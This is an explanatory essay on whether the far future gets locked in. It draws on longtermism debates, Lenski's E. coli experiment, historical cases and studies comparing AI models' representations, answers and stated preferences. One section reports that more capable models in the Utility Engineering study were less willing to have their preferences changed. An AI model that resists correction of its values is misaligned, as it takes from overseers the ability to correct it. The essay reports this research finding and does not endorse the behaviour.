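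Several of these developments could also make change easier. An immortal ruler has more time to change her mind, and people who can edit their own values may keep doing so. Immortality might also matter less than it seems, because the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, according to an analysis by Sandberg that Finnveden and his co-authors cite. MacAskill himself says a dictator might later give up power or reflect deeply on what to do with it.

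So the mechanisms matter mainly if powerful people want to use them. MacAskill thinks some will, because people have often tried to entrench their power or ideology, and because lasting power helps with almost any goal. Even a democrat who wants to control nothing else might want to permanently prevent a fascist takeover.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. The first draw from the copying urn reduces the variance in the final share by exactly a third. If that draw is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority, but every final share is still possible. A fall of a third in the variance reduces the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, by only about 18%. So even if MacAskill is right, the century would change the odds but leave most of the outcome undecided. His figure also measures a loss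 of openness only if the fall comes from events and not from better forecasts.

The estimate is surprising given MacAskill's earlier claim that our era is very unlikely to be especially influential. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's definition of influence was ambiguous and criticised both of his arguments. If civilisation lasts for millions of centuries and one of them settles a third of the outcome, that century is exceptional, although the people living in it might not know how to steer the outcome.

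MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* compares the present to molten glass, which a glassblower can still shape before it cools, because different moral worldviews are competing and none has won. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a critical review on the blog Crooked Timber, objects that he undermines this comparison when he describes the modern world as homogeneous, with a single global culture. The objection has some force, because if most powerful people already share the values that will shape AI, the range of likely outcomes has narrowed before the century's big events begin. But a shared culture could still change, and small differences within it might matter a great deal once machines could act on them.

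### Would the effects wash out?

Most actions leave no visible trace after a few centuries. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, uses this to argue against *longtermism*, the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. If an action's intended benefit has a 50% chance of disappearing each century, its chance of lasting a billion years (ten million centuries) is one in 2^10,000,000. Schwitzgebel then supposes that people lock in good values, with only a 1% chance of failure per million years. The chance that the benefit lasts a billion years is still only 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

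These figures concern intended benefits. Schwitzgebel accepts that every action may also have chaotic effects that last forever, such as changing how grains of sand lie on a beach. Present actions could therefore change the distant future without anyone being able to tell whether they had made it better or worse. In the balancing urn, by contrast, later draws cancel the effects of earlier ones. Effects must disappear in this way for the wash-out objection to support the view that the outcome is fixed.

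Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), offers a model in which they do. Suppose an action makes it more likely that the world will be in some state S, such as containing an intelligent civilisation. *Nullifying events* then occur at a constant average rate of *r* per year. Each one puts the world into S, or takes it out of S, whatever its state was before. A war that destroyed civilisation would be one example, and the arrival of aliens who settled an empty Earth would be another. After the first nullifying event, the original action makes no difference. The probability that its effect survives for *t* years is

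e^(−*rt*).

At one event per 100,000 years, *r* is 0.00001. An effect has a 37% chance of surviving for 100,000 years but only a 0.0045% chance of surviving for a million. Other rates give very different results:

| Average time between events | Time until survival chance falls to half | Chance after 10,000 years | Chance after 1 million years | Chance after 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
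| 1,000 years | 693 years | 0.0045% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 100,000 years | 69,000 years | 90% | 0.0045% | practically 0 |
| 100 million years | 69 million years | 99.99% | 99% | 0.0045% |

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on public health in poor countries. He mostly chooses pessimistic values for the other quantities, such as how much the money would reduce the risk. If humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk is better if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event in 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, *r* must be below about 0.000000012, or one event in 83 million years, for reducing extinction risk to be better. The first limit is higher because a spreading civilisation keeps gaining resources, so for a long time the value at stake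 grows faster than the chance of survival shrinks.

An effect can also matter without lasting forever. In the space-faring version with *r* at 0.00001, nearly all the expected benefit arrives within the next one to two million years. That is long enough for it to outweigh the benefit from public health, but far too short to determine a permanent end state.

At any constant rate above zero, every effect eventually fades away. The case for lock-in therefore depends on the rate falling over time. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how this might happen. A world government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then use those twenty years to prepare for the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

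Longer terms alone would not be enough. Suppose each term is twice as long as the last, but the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each one. It has about a 17% chance of surviving seventeen terms, which together last 1.3 million years, and that chance keeps falling towards zero as more terms pass. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves with each term, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. To have any chance of lasting for ever, it needs the risks to shrink fast enough that their sum over endless terms is finite.

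There is no direct evidence about whether a lock-in would last. Tarsney points out that most of the dangers that worry people most today were unimaginable a hundred years ago, so new dangers may replace those that people learn to control. A defender of lock-in could reply that dangerous inventions will run out once every technology exists. Schwitzgebel worries that a rigid system might be unable to deal with a problem its founders hadn't foreseen. That worry applies less to an institution that keeps its aims but changes its methods. He also doubts that creative, intelligent descendants would let anyone bind them to present values. This objection is strong if future minds develop freely, but much weaker if people can design minds that want to keep the founders' values.

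When the rate is uncertain, an effect is more likely to last than a single best guess of the rate would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *r* is 0.001 and a 10% chance that it is 0.0000001. After a million years, an effect still has about a 9% chance of surviving, nearly all of it from the lower rate. Using the average of the two rates would put the chance at practically zero. Tarsney finds that allowing for uncertainty makes the case for longtermism considerably more robust, but may also make it depend on tiny chances of enormous benefits, which some people consider a poor basis for decisions.

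People who accept the wash-out objection often make an exception for extinction because it is permanent. MacAskill doubts that extinction is such an exception. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if no intelligent species ever evolved here again, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. Preventing human extinction would then mainly determine who lives here. Anyone who expects humans to do better than their replacements is already predicting that the distant future will depend on who is in charge. It would be odd to accept that prediction but dismiss every similar one about which humans, or which machines, end up in charge.

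Tarsney thinks ignorance is a more serious obstacle than lack of power. Someone who knew the probability of every consequence of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's most important people and institutions, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to convince them to follow it. An ordinary person could physically type the same book, but doesn't know what to put in it.

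## What do evolution and human history show about contingency?

Nobody knows a rule for civilisations that would let us calculate how much early events matter, as we can for an urn whose rule is known. The best evidence therefore comes from long processes that have already run, such as the evolution of life. Biologists have argued about evolution in much the same terms as people now argue about superintelligence.

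In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould described the animals of the Burgess Shale, a bed of fossils about 500 million years old. He believed they had a far wider range of body plans than animals have today. If other plans had survived, their descendants would have looked nothing like the animals we know. Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to that time and letting it run again. He doubted that even a million replays would produce anything like human beings.

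Simon Conway Morris, who had helped to reinterpret those same fossils, thinks a replay would look much more familiar. He bases his case in *Evolution* (Conway Morris, 2010) on *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages evolve similar features. Frogs in Madagascar and Asia separately evolved similar specialists for similar habitats. Madagascar's poisonous frogs have no counterpart in Asia but closely resemble the poison-arrow frogs of the American tropics. Flight evolved at least twice, and perhaps four times, among the two-legged dinosaurs called theropods. He concludes that evolution has surprisingly few possible outcomes.

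Some of this disagreement is about the level of description. A replay of evolution that produced flying, swimming and thinking animals but no humans would support both Conway Morris's view and Gould's remark about humans.

Gould's use of the word "contingency" caused more confusion because he meant two things by it. *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, a review of the evidence by Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), follows the philosopher John Beatty in separating them. One is *unpredictability*, meaning that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The other is *causal dependence*, meaning that a different past would have led to a different outcome. A process can have either without the other. A music box's tune depends on which cylinder was put in, but the same cylinder always plays the same tune. A lottery is unpredictable, but earlier draws don't affect later ones.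 In evolution the two usually occur together, because the order in which mutations arise is a matter of chance, and an early mutation can change the effects of later ones.

Biologists have tested for unpredictability in bacteria by starting several identical populations and seeing whether they stay alike. They have also restarted a bacterial population from different points in its past to test for causal dependence.

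### Twelve flasks

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. Each lives in its own flask, in the same broth at the same temperature. Every day his team moves 1% of each population into fresh broth, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. The team freezes a sample every 500 generations and can revive it later. The populations never exchange genes, so they can diverge only through mutation, natural selection and the chance loss of variants. By 2018 they had passed 65,000 generations.

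The twelve populations have evolved alike in many ways. All of them grow faster than their ancestor, have larger cells and compete much better in the broth. Their fitness rose quickly at first and then more slowly. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that at least three genes had changed in all twelve populations, although most genes had not changed in any. Even when the same gene changed, the exact mutation usually differed. The populations are therefore very similar in fitness, fairly similar in which genes changed, and different in their specific mutations.

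The populations also differed in ways that their similar fitness in the broth did not show. After 2,000 generations, their fitness gains varied about a hundred times as much on two new sugars, maltose and lactose, as on glucose, the sugar in the broth. Selection had made the populations alike mainly in the conditions in which they evolved.

The broth also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, so a mutant that could would have a large food supply to itself. For more than 30,000 generations no such mutant appeared, although each population went through billions of mutations, enough for nearly every simple change to the DNA to occur many times. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved a weak ability to grow on citrate. Its descendants improved on this, and soon after generation 33,000 the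 population grew to several times its former size. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that after 30 years this was still the only one of the twelve populations to have evolved the ability.

The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only in cells already carrying certain earlier ones. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from different dates and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, old and recent samples should have been equally likely to produce citrate users.

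No citrate-using mutants appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its rate is below 3/*n*, which for the ancestor is about one in 2.8 trillion cells. Later samples were significantly more likely to evolve citrate use. When populations were restarted from 16 different generations, citrate use evolved again only in those from generation 20,000 or later. Some enabling mutation had therefore appeared by then, more than 10,000 generations before its effect became visible. Even the later cells rarely evolved citrate use, so this mutation made the outcome possible but not certain.

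Timing mattered as well. According to the 2018 review by Blount and colleagues, a weak ability to use citrate would have helped the ancestor slightly, but cells that used glucose better were taking over so quickly that a citrate user could not have kept up. Better glucose use then made the ability harmful, until further mutations made it slightly useful again. By that time the rapid takeovers had ended, and weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve.

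In another flask, one of two competing lineages had lower fitness at first but eventually drove the other extinct. When researchers replayed the contest, they found that the winning lineage was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations. Someone who had measured only the lineages' initial fitness would have predicted the wrong winner.

Conway Morris accepts that the citrate result was a matter of luck but calls it "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Most other microbes can use citrate, and wild *E. coli* sometimes gain the ability from plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), Minnich and Hovde, whose own group has worked on citrate use, also question how much the long wait shows about contingency. Blount and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have obtained new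 citrate users in the laboratory, but say this took prolonged, intense selection for that one trait.

These are good reasons to think that life on Earth would eventually have evolved the ability to use citrate, but weaker reasons to think that a particular population would have done so within 30 years. If a singularity leads to early lock-in, the shorter timescale is the relevant one, because a tendency that takes a billion years and countless lineages to appear can't do much to fix an outcome that people or machines settle in a century.

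### How much a shared past matters

Selection sometimes removes the effects of history. In one experiment, biologists took a clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. They started three new populations from each clone and grew them on maltose for 1,000 generations. The clones differed greatly in fitness on maltose at first, but their descendants soon became similar in fitness.

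Caribbean lizards offer a natural version of this experiment. Jonathan Losos and his colleagues showed in 1998 that anole lizards on several large islands had separately evolved much the same set of specialists. For instance, those that live on narrow twigs have short legs, while those that run on the ground and lower trunks have long ones. Blount recounts that Gould was unimpressed because he had come to think that a fair replay must start in the distant past, whereas the anoles began as close relatives with similar bodies.

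More distant relatives often solve the same problem in different ways, each using the body it inherited. Woodpeckers dig grubs out of dead wood with their beaks. The aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, gnaws through the wood with its teeth and hooks the grubs out with a long, thin finger.

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, which they chose for variety, and compared them with cases from nature. In much of the evidence, they found that closely related populations often respond to the same conditions in similar ways, but that different responses become more likely the longer their ancestors have lived apart. There were exceptions to this trend. In one study, five matching populations of algae adapted to extra carbon dioxide in two starkly different ways.

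Repetition among close relatives is also ambiguous evidence. In his 2011 thesis, Blount pointed out that a shared past can rule out most options before a replay begins. If twelve populations evolve the same way because their ancestor made only that outcome easy to reach, the outcome depends on the ancestor. Repetition is strong evidence that selection alone fixed the outcome only if the populations reach the best state available in that environment.

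### Farming, telephones and keyboards

In 1862 a Union soldier in the American Civil War found a copy of General Lee's orders wrapped around some cigars. The discovery helped the Union army confront Lee at Antietam a few days later. In MSUToday (2018), Blount asks what would have happened if nobody had dropped the cigars. He adds that human history, unlike evolution, lacks the deterministic force of natural selection, which would suggest that history is more contingent than evolution.

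Yet some of the largest changes in history happened more than once. Between about 11,500 and 4,000 years ago, people independently began to farm in the Fertile Crescent, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America. These were not fully separate trials, because all the farmers belonged to one species and began after the last ice age. In a 2001 paper, Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued that ice-age climates had been too dry and variable for farming, with too little carbon dioxide in the air. The repeated origins show that humans in a mild, stable climate tend to take up farming somewhere, but they show less about intelligent species in general.

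Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). They argued that an invention becomes very likely once a culture contains its parts.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 why lists like this need careful interpretation. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, about 368 apples are chosen by no one, 368 by one man and 264 by two or more. So 42% of the chosen apples are chosen by more than one man, even though more than a third of all the apples are missed. Simultaneous inventions could likewise be common even if people were missing many possible inventions. The missed ones may be found later,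 so the example casts more doubt on the idea that discoveries come in a fixed order than on Bostrom's claim that research will eventually find every basic capability.

The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example of a small accident with lasting effects. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economist Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them, so an early lead grew, as in the majority urn. David thought the market had settled on an inferior layout, because the US Navy had found in tests that typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival keyboard soon gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining.

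Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy tests and evidence that Dvorak had been involved in them. A 1956 government study had found no advantage in retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that nobody had shown QWERTY to be much worse than its rival.

The critics make a good case against the claim that the market chose badly, but QWERTY could still have won by accident. If several layouts work about equally well, competition doesn't favor any of them, and a small early event can decide which one wins. The critics' evidence therefore fits a contingent choice between similar options, and it counts mainly against the idea that people can get stuck with a much worse option because of past events.

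The abolition of slavery raises the same question about values. Slavery had existed in many societies for thousands of years before Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of its empire in 1833. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the British campaign grew out of unusual circumstances, including the political crisis that followed the American Revolution. MacAskill draws on this work in *What We Owe the Future* to argue that slavery could have persisted in an industrial world.

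Others think stronger forces drove abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean plantations lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave system was still thriving when Parliament banned the trade. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom, most successfully in the revolution that began in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, in 1791.

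Most other countries abolished slavery over the following century, but they don't count as independent cases of convergence because Britain used treaties, money and its navy to press many of them to end the slave trade. Drescher's evidence makes it harder to explain abolition by profit alone. It doesn't settle whether growing wealth, wage labour and popular politics would have ended slavery later without that particular campaign, and we have no other industrial world to compare with ours.

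### Which cases people remember

People noticed most of these examples because of how they turned out. A biologist who collects convergences will find hundreds, but nobody keeps a full list of the features that could have evolved twice and didn't. People remember the papers lost with the cigars because a battle followed, but most lost papers change nothing. Losos says in WashU's *Replaying the tape of life* that adding to the two lists is not useful, and that biologists should ask why convergence happens in some cases and not others.

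The existence of humans is an extreme case of this bias. Anyone who asks how likely intelligent beings were to evolve must live in a history that produced them. We would find ourselves in such a history whether intelligence evolves on nearly every suitable planet or on one in a trillion.

Lenski's experiment avoids part of the problem because he set up all twelve populations before anyone knew the results. But twelve is a small sample, and only one population evolved citrate use. If each population had the same chance of evolving it in that time, the 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from about 0.2% to 38%. Citrate use also attracts attention because it is unusual. The twelve populations changed in similar ways on most of the traits that researchers measured.

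### When competition makes change look fixed

Blount's remark that history has no equivalent of natural selection may go too far. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe describes a partial equivalent, which he calls *military–economic adaptationism*. Societies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves. Some bring more wealth or military strength, and the societies that adopt them tend to conquer other societies, outgrow them or be imitated by them. Over time these technologies and ways of organising spread, whether or not people would have chosen them freely.

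Japan illustrates the process. For more than two centuries its rulers limited firearms and foreign trade, which they could do safely while the country was at peace and far from strong rivals. After American warships arrived in 1853, that policy became dangerous, and within a few decades Japan had factories, railways and a modern army and navy.

Dafoe argues that whether technological change looks open or determined depends heavily on the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one factory or one decade sees people argue, choose and make mistakes, while someone who compares continents over centuries sees similar technologies spread almost everywhere. Both can be right, because competition removes choices that sacrifice too much power but doesn't settle the details. Change looks most determined when rivals are strong, when a technology gives its users a large advantage, and when the losers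 have had enough time to adapt or disappear.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that predictions of an AI transformation rest heavily on assumptions about history that technical knowledge can't settle. They add that people who believe such a transformation is coming have a reason to race to be first. Their racing can then help bring it about, and a later observer might conclude that the race had been unavoidable.

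### What planning agents would change

Agents that plan can search for solutions that evolution reaches only by luck. Selection for citrate use couldn't favour the early mutations that would later make it possible. A planner that wanted to use citrate could accept several useless or harmful steps to get there. Better search should make civilisations' methods more alike, because bad luck is less likely to keep a civilisation from a useful invention for long.

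Copying can either reduce contingency or spread its effects. Lenski's sealed flasks stopped a successful population from passing its discovery to the other eleven, whereas companies and countries copy one another all the time. If one method is clearly better, copying helps each civilisation adopt it soon after someone there finds it. If several options are about equally good, copying can spread an accident across a whole world, so a practice can be universal in one world without being likely in others. Nearly everyone who types in English uses QWERTY, for example, but this doesn't show that people in a replayed history would use it too.

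Bacteria also can't agree to stop competing. If more capable agents agreed to stop, for instance by forming a singleton, the pressure Dafoe describes would weaken and the agents' aims would matter more.

Evolution experiments provide little evidence about what powerful agents would aim for. Lenski's team decided what counted as success for all twelve populations by choosing the broth they grew in, whereas powerful agents could decide this for themselves. Similar solutions to a fixed problem are therefore decent evidence that civilisations will develop similar technology, but much weaker evidence that they will use it for the same purpose. The abolition of slavery is more direct evidence about purposes, but historians still disagree about how easily it could have failed.

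The finding about close relatives may apply better to machines. If the most powerful machines all descend from a few similar systems, they may develop in similar ways even without competition. The outcome would then depend heavily on their shared starting point, which might have been different in another history.

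## What do present AI systems show?

Many companies have built capable AI systems, so researchers can compare them and check whether they become more alike as they improve. Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which learn to predict text from enormous amounts of writing. Developers then train them further to behave as helpful assistants, a stage called *post-training*. Two models can resemble each other in how they represent the world, in the answers they give and in what they seem to prefer, but only the last of these similarities bears directly on final goals.

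### How networks sort the world

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. If we treat each list as a point in space, we can see which inputs lie close together. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one network learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

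Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the evidence came from how people measured similarity. Some similarity scores rise when representations are longer lists of numbers, even if the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which tends to be higher for deeper networks because there are more pairs to search. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which picture went with which text, found the best match each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

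They applied this to 1,024 pictures with matching text and 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its likeness to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. Another measure counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Chance would produce an overlap of 10/1023, or about 1%. On this measure, the correlation with ability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. More capable language models were increasingly similar to vision models in which inputs they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them.

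You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and more capable networks shared more of the tree's links. When they also required the lengths of the links to match, the trend faded. They weighted each shared link by

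exp(−|difference in log distance| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If two networks disagree by 10% about a distance, the link counts for 0.91 when τ is 1 but for less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01. The strict tests demand almost identical distances, so it isn't surprising that networks fail them.

This is probably the best evidence that separately built systems converge for reasons other than copying, because some of the vision networks learned from images without any text. Plausibly, they converge because they all learned about the same world. But we would expect competent machines to agree in this way whatever their goals. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to make people happy would both need to represent a wolf as more like a dog than like a spoon. The agreement is also incomplete. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites studies in which networks differed measurably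 when only the *random seed* (the number that sets a network's starting values, among other things) changed.

### Many models, one metaphor

Language models often give similar answers even when a question has no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, and each model answered each request 50 times. They compared answers using a score that is close to 1 when two passages have nearly the same meaning. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of them compared it to a river. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

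These scores mean little without a baseline. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but those pairs don't share a topic, and Jiang and colleagues describe them in their revised text only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even under settings meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same request.

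Nobody knows whether people would have given more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also found that users can partly reduce this sameness by rewording the prompt. The most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoids clichés, cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

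*The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 questions with many equally good answers to 105 models, eight times each. It asked for single words, which avoids the problem of measuring similarity between passages. On one question, 95% of the answers were "oak". When models named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% of their answers were "mustard". The most conformist models were heavily post-trained assistants from the major companies, and the most divergent had only light post-training or a special persona. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist from one release to the next, but Claude's fifth generation reversed that trend.

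This pattern is hard to explain if conformity comes from intelligence itself. It suggests that post-training strongly affects how much a model conforms, and that a company's newer models can conform less than its older ones.

Models can also disagree sharply when a question has no stock answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models predict where 20 kinds of American traveller would fly. Two versions of Meta's Llama, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, predicted the same top destination for only 30% of the traveller types. Their top five destinations overlapped by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. If models converged on a single view of the world as they grew, two from the same family should have agreed more.

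### Do their preferences converge?

A more direct test is to ask models what they want. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer. For each event *x* they estimated an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), on the assumption that a model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

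Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose the better event about 76% of the time.

This formula was a better fit for more capable models, meaning those with higher scores on a broad exam called MMLU. Those models also had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. The utilities of the capable models were also more alike, a pattern Mazeika and colleagues call *utility convergence*.

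Some of this increase could reflect clearer preferences in more capable models, even if the models' underlying preferences were equally similar at every level of ability. Weaker models answer less consistently, and this noise lowers the measured correlation between them. If the true utilities of two models have a correlation of 0.8, the measured correlation will be only 0.4 when noise makes up half the variance in each set of measurements, and 0.76 when it makes up 5%.

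Two of their other findings bear on the arguments about shared means. More capable models were less willing to have their preferences changed, as Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity predicts. They were also more averse to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force. Models moderately favoured other kinds of power, with no trend as capability increased. These findings don't fit the simple view that more capable systems want more power of every kind, but the models were assistants whose developers had trained them to give harmless answers.

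Critics doubt that a single list of utilities describes a model well. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) argues that deployment context reshapes a model's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines the remaining inconsistencies, which Mazeika and colleagues treat as noise, and finds that they persist and form patterns when the wording and order of the options stay fixed. For example, in choices about whose lives to save, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ranked whole blocks of options in ways that no single ordering could explain.

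A single ranking can still predict most choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), rankings fitted to seven models predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting. However, the paper's main finding is a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. If a model's stated preference for an outcome doesn't make it work harder to get that outcome, the preference may be a poor guide to what the model would do with real power.

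Not every moral view shifts with model size, either. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found no systematic link between a model's size and its willingness to endorse limits on human rights in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. It tested only three or four sizes in each family, so it could have missed a weak trend.

### Two copies of Claude

A conversation between models lets small tendencies build up, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. In May 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's testing) for Claude Opus 4 that described free conversations between two copies of the model. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to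 exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's statement that the pattern emerged without intentional training. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Anthropic's Kyle Fish about the tests, said it appeared even when the two copies began as adversaries. But when the models could end a conversation at any time, they usually stopped after about seven turns and never reached the blissful stage, so the attractor did not affect how those conversations ended.

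One explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerates the tendencies in the other's replies. If every reply strengthened a tendency by 10%, the tendency would be about 17 times as strong after 30 replies. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this with repeatedly feeding an AI-generated picture back into an image generator, which usually ends in caricature. Such a process can turn a bias too small to notice in a single answer into the main feature of the end state.

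Later versions of Claude settled on different subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers seven models, each of which held 200 conversations of 30 turns. Consciousness was the most common topic for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%). For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%). In an informal outside test, *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, three Claude models fell into patterns that were hard to break and differed from model to model. In one pattern, the copies kept saying goodbye. If intelligent conversation naturally led to bliss, the later models' conversations should have led there too.

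Ko and Geiping ran debates between language models from several companies, on 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each. When both speakers were copies of one model, the debates started alike and then drifted towards endings typical of that model. The endings stayed similar when the researchers changed the random seed or removed the instruction to take sides.

Their main measure of separation sets too low a threshold. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endings by the spread of one model's own endings, and they treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But two models with identical distributions of endings would score 2, and half of the eight models scored less than that. The differences in style are clearer. On a scale from 0 to 1, an AI judge gave Claude Haiku 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5.

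Pairing different models narrowed the gap between their endings by 24% on average. The gap shrank by 68% for two small GPT models but grew slightly for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved about 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endings, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%, and models that talked with Haiku began to comment more on the conversation. A world of interacting systems might therefore end up far from the average of its members, in a state that depends on which systems took part and which were hardest to influence.

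### Whether groups reach the same norms

Agreement within one group doesn't show that other groups would agree on the same thing. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested whether groups of language-model agents would reach agreement and whether different groups would agree on the same thing. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and scored points if their names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet whole groups settled on a shared name.

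Some names won more often than others across separate groups, even when individual agents had shown no preference at the start. If nothing had favoured any name, the groups should have settled on different ones, as repeated runs of the majority urn end in different colours. The interactions between agents made the groups' choices more predictable. A large enough committed minority could still overturn an established convention.

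Ko and Geiping also review experiments that had differing results. In one, populations of agents moved towards agreement through persuasion. In another, agents tended towards the scientific consensus, which the researchers traced to shared training. A 2026 study by Shimao and colleagues found conditions in which the opinions in a network of models became chaotic, so groups don't always settle. Nearly all the earlier experiments used copies of a single model, so they provide little evidence about whether groups of separately built machines would adopt the same norms. A convention about names is also much easier to agree on than one about who should get scarce resources.

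### Alike in training, different elsewhere

Models that perform almost identically in ordinary tests can behave very differently in unfamiliar conditions. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, using the same examples each time and changing only the random seed. On new sentences of the familiar kind, all 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second, and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

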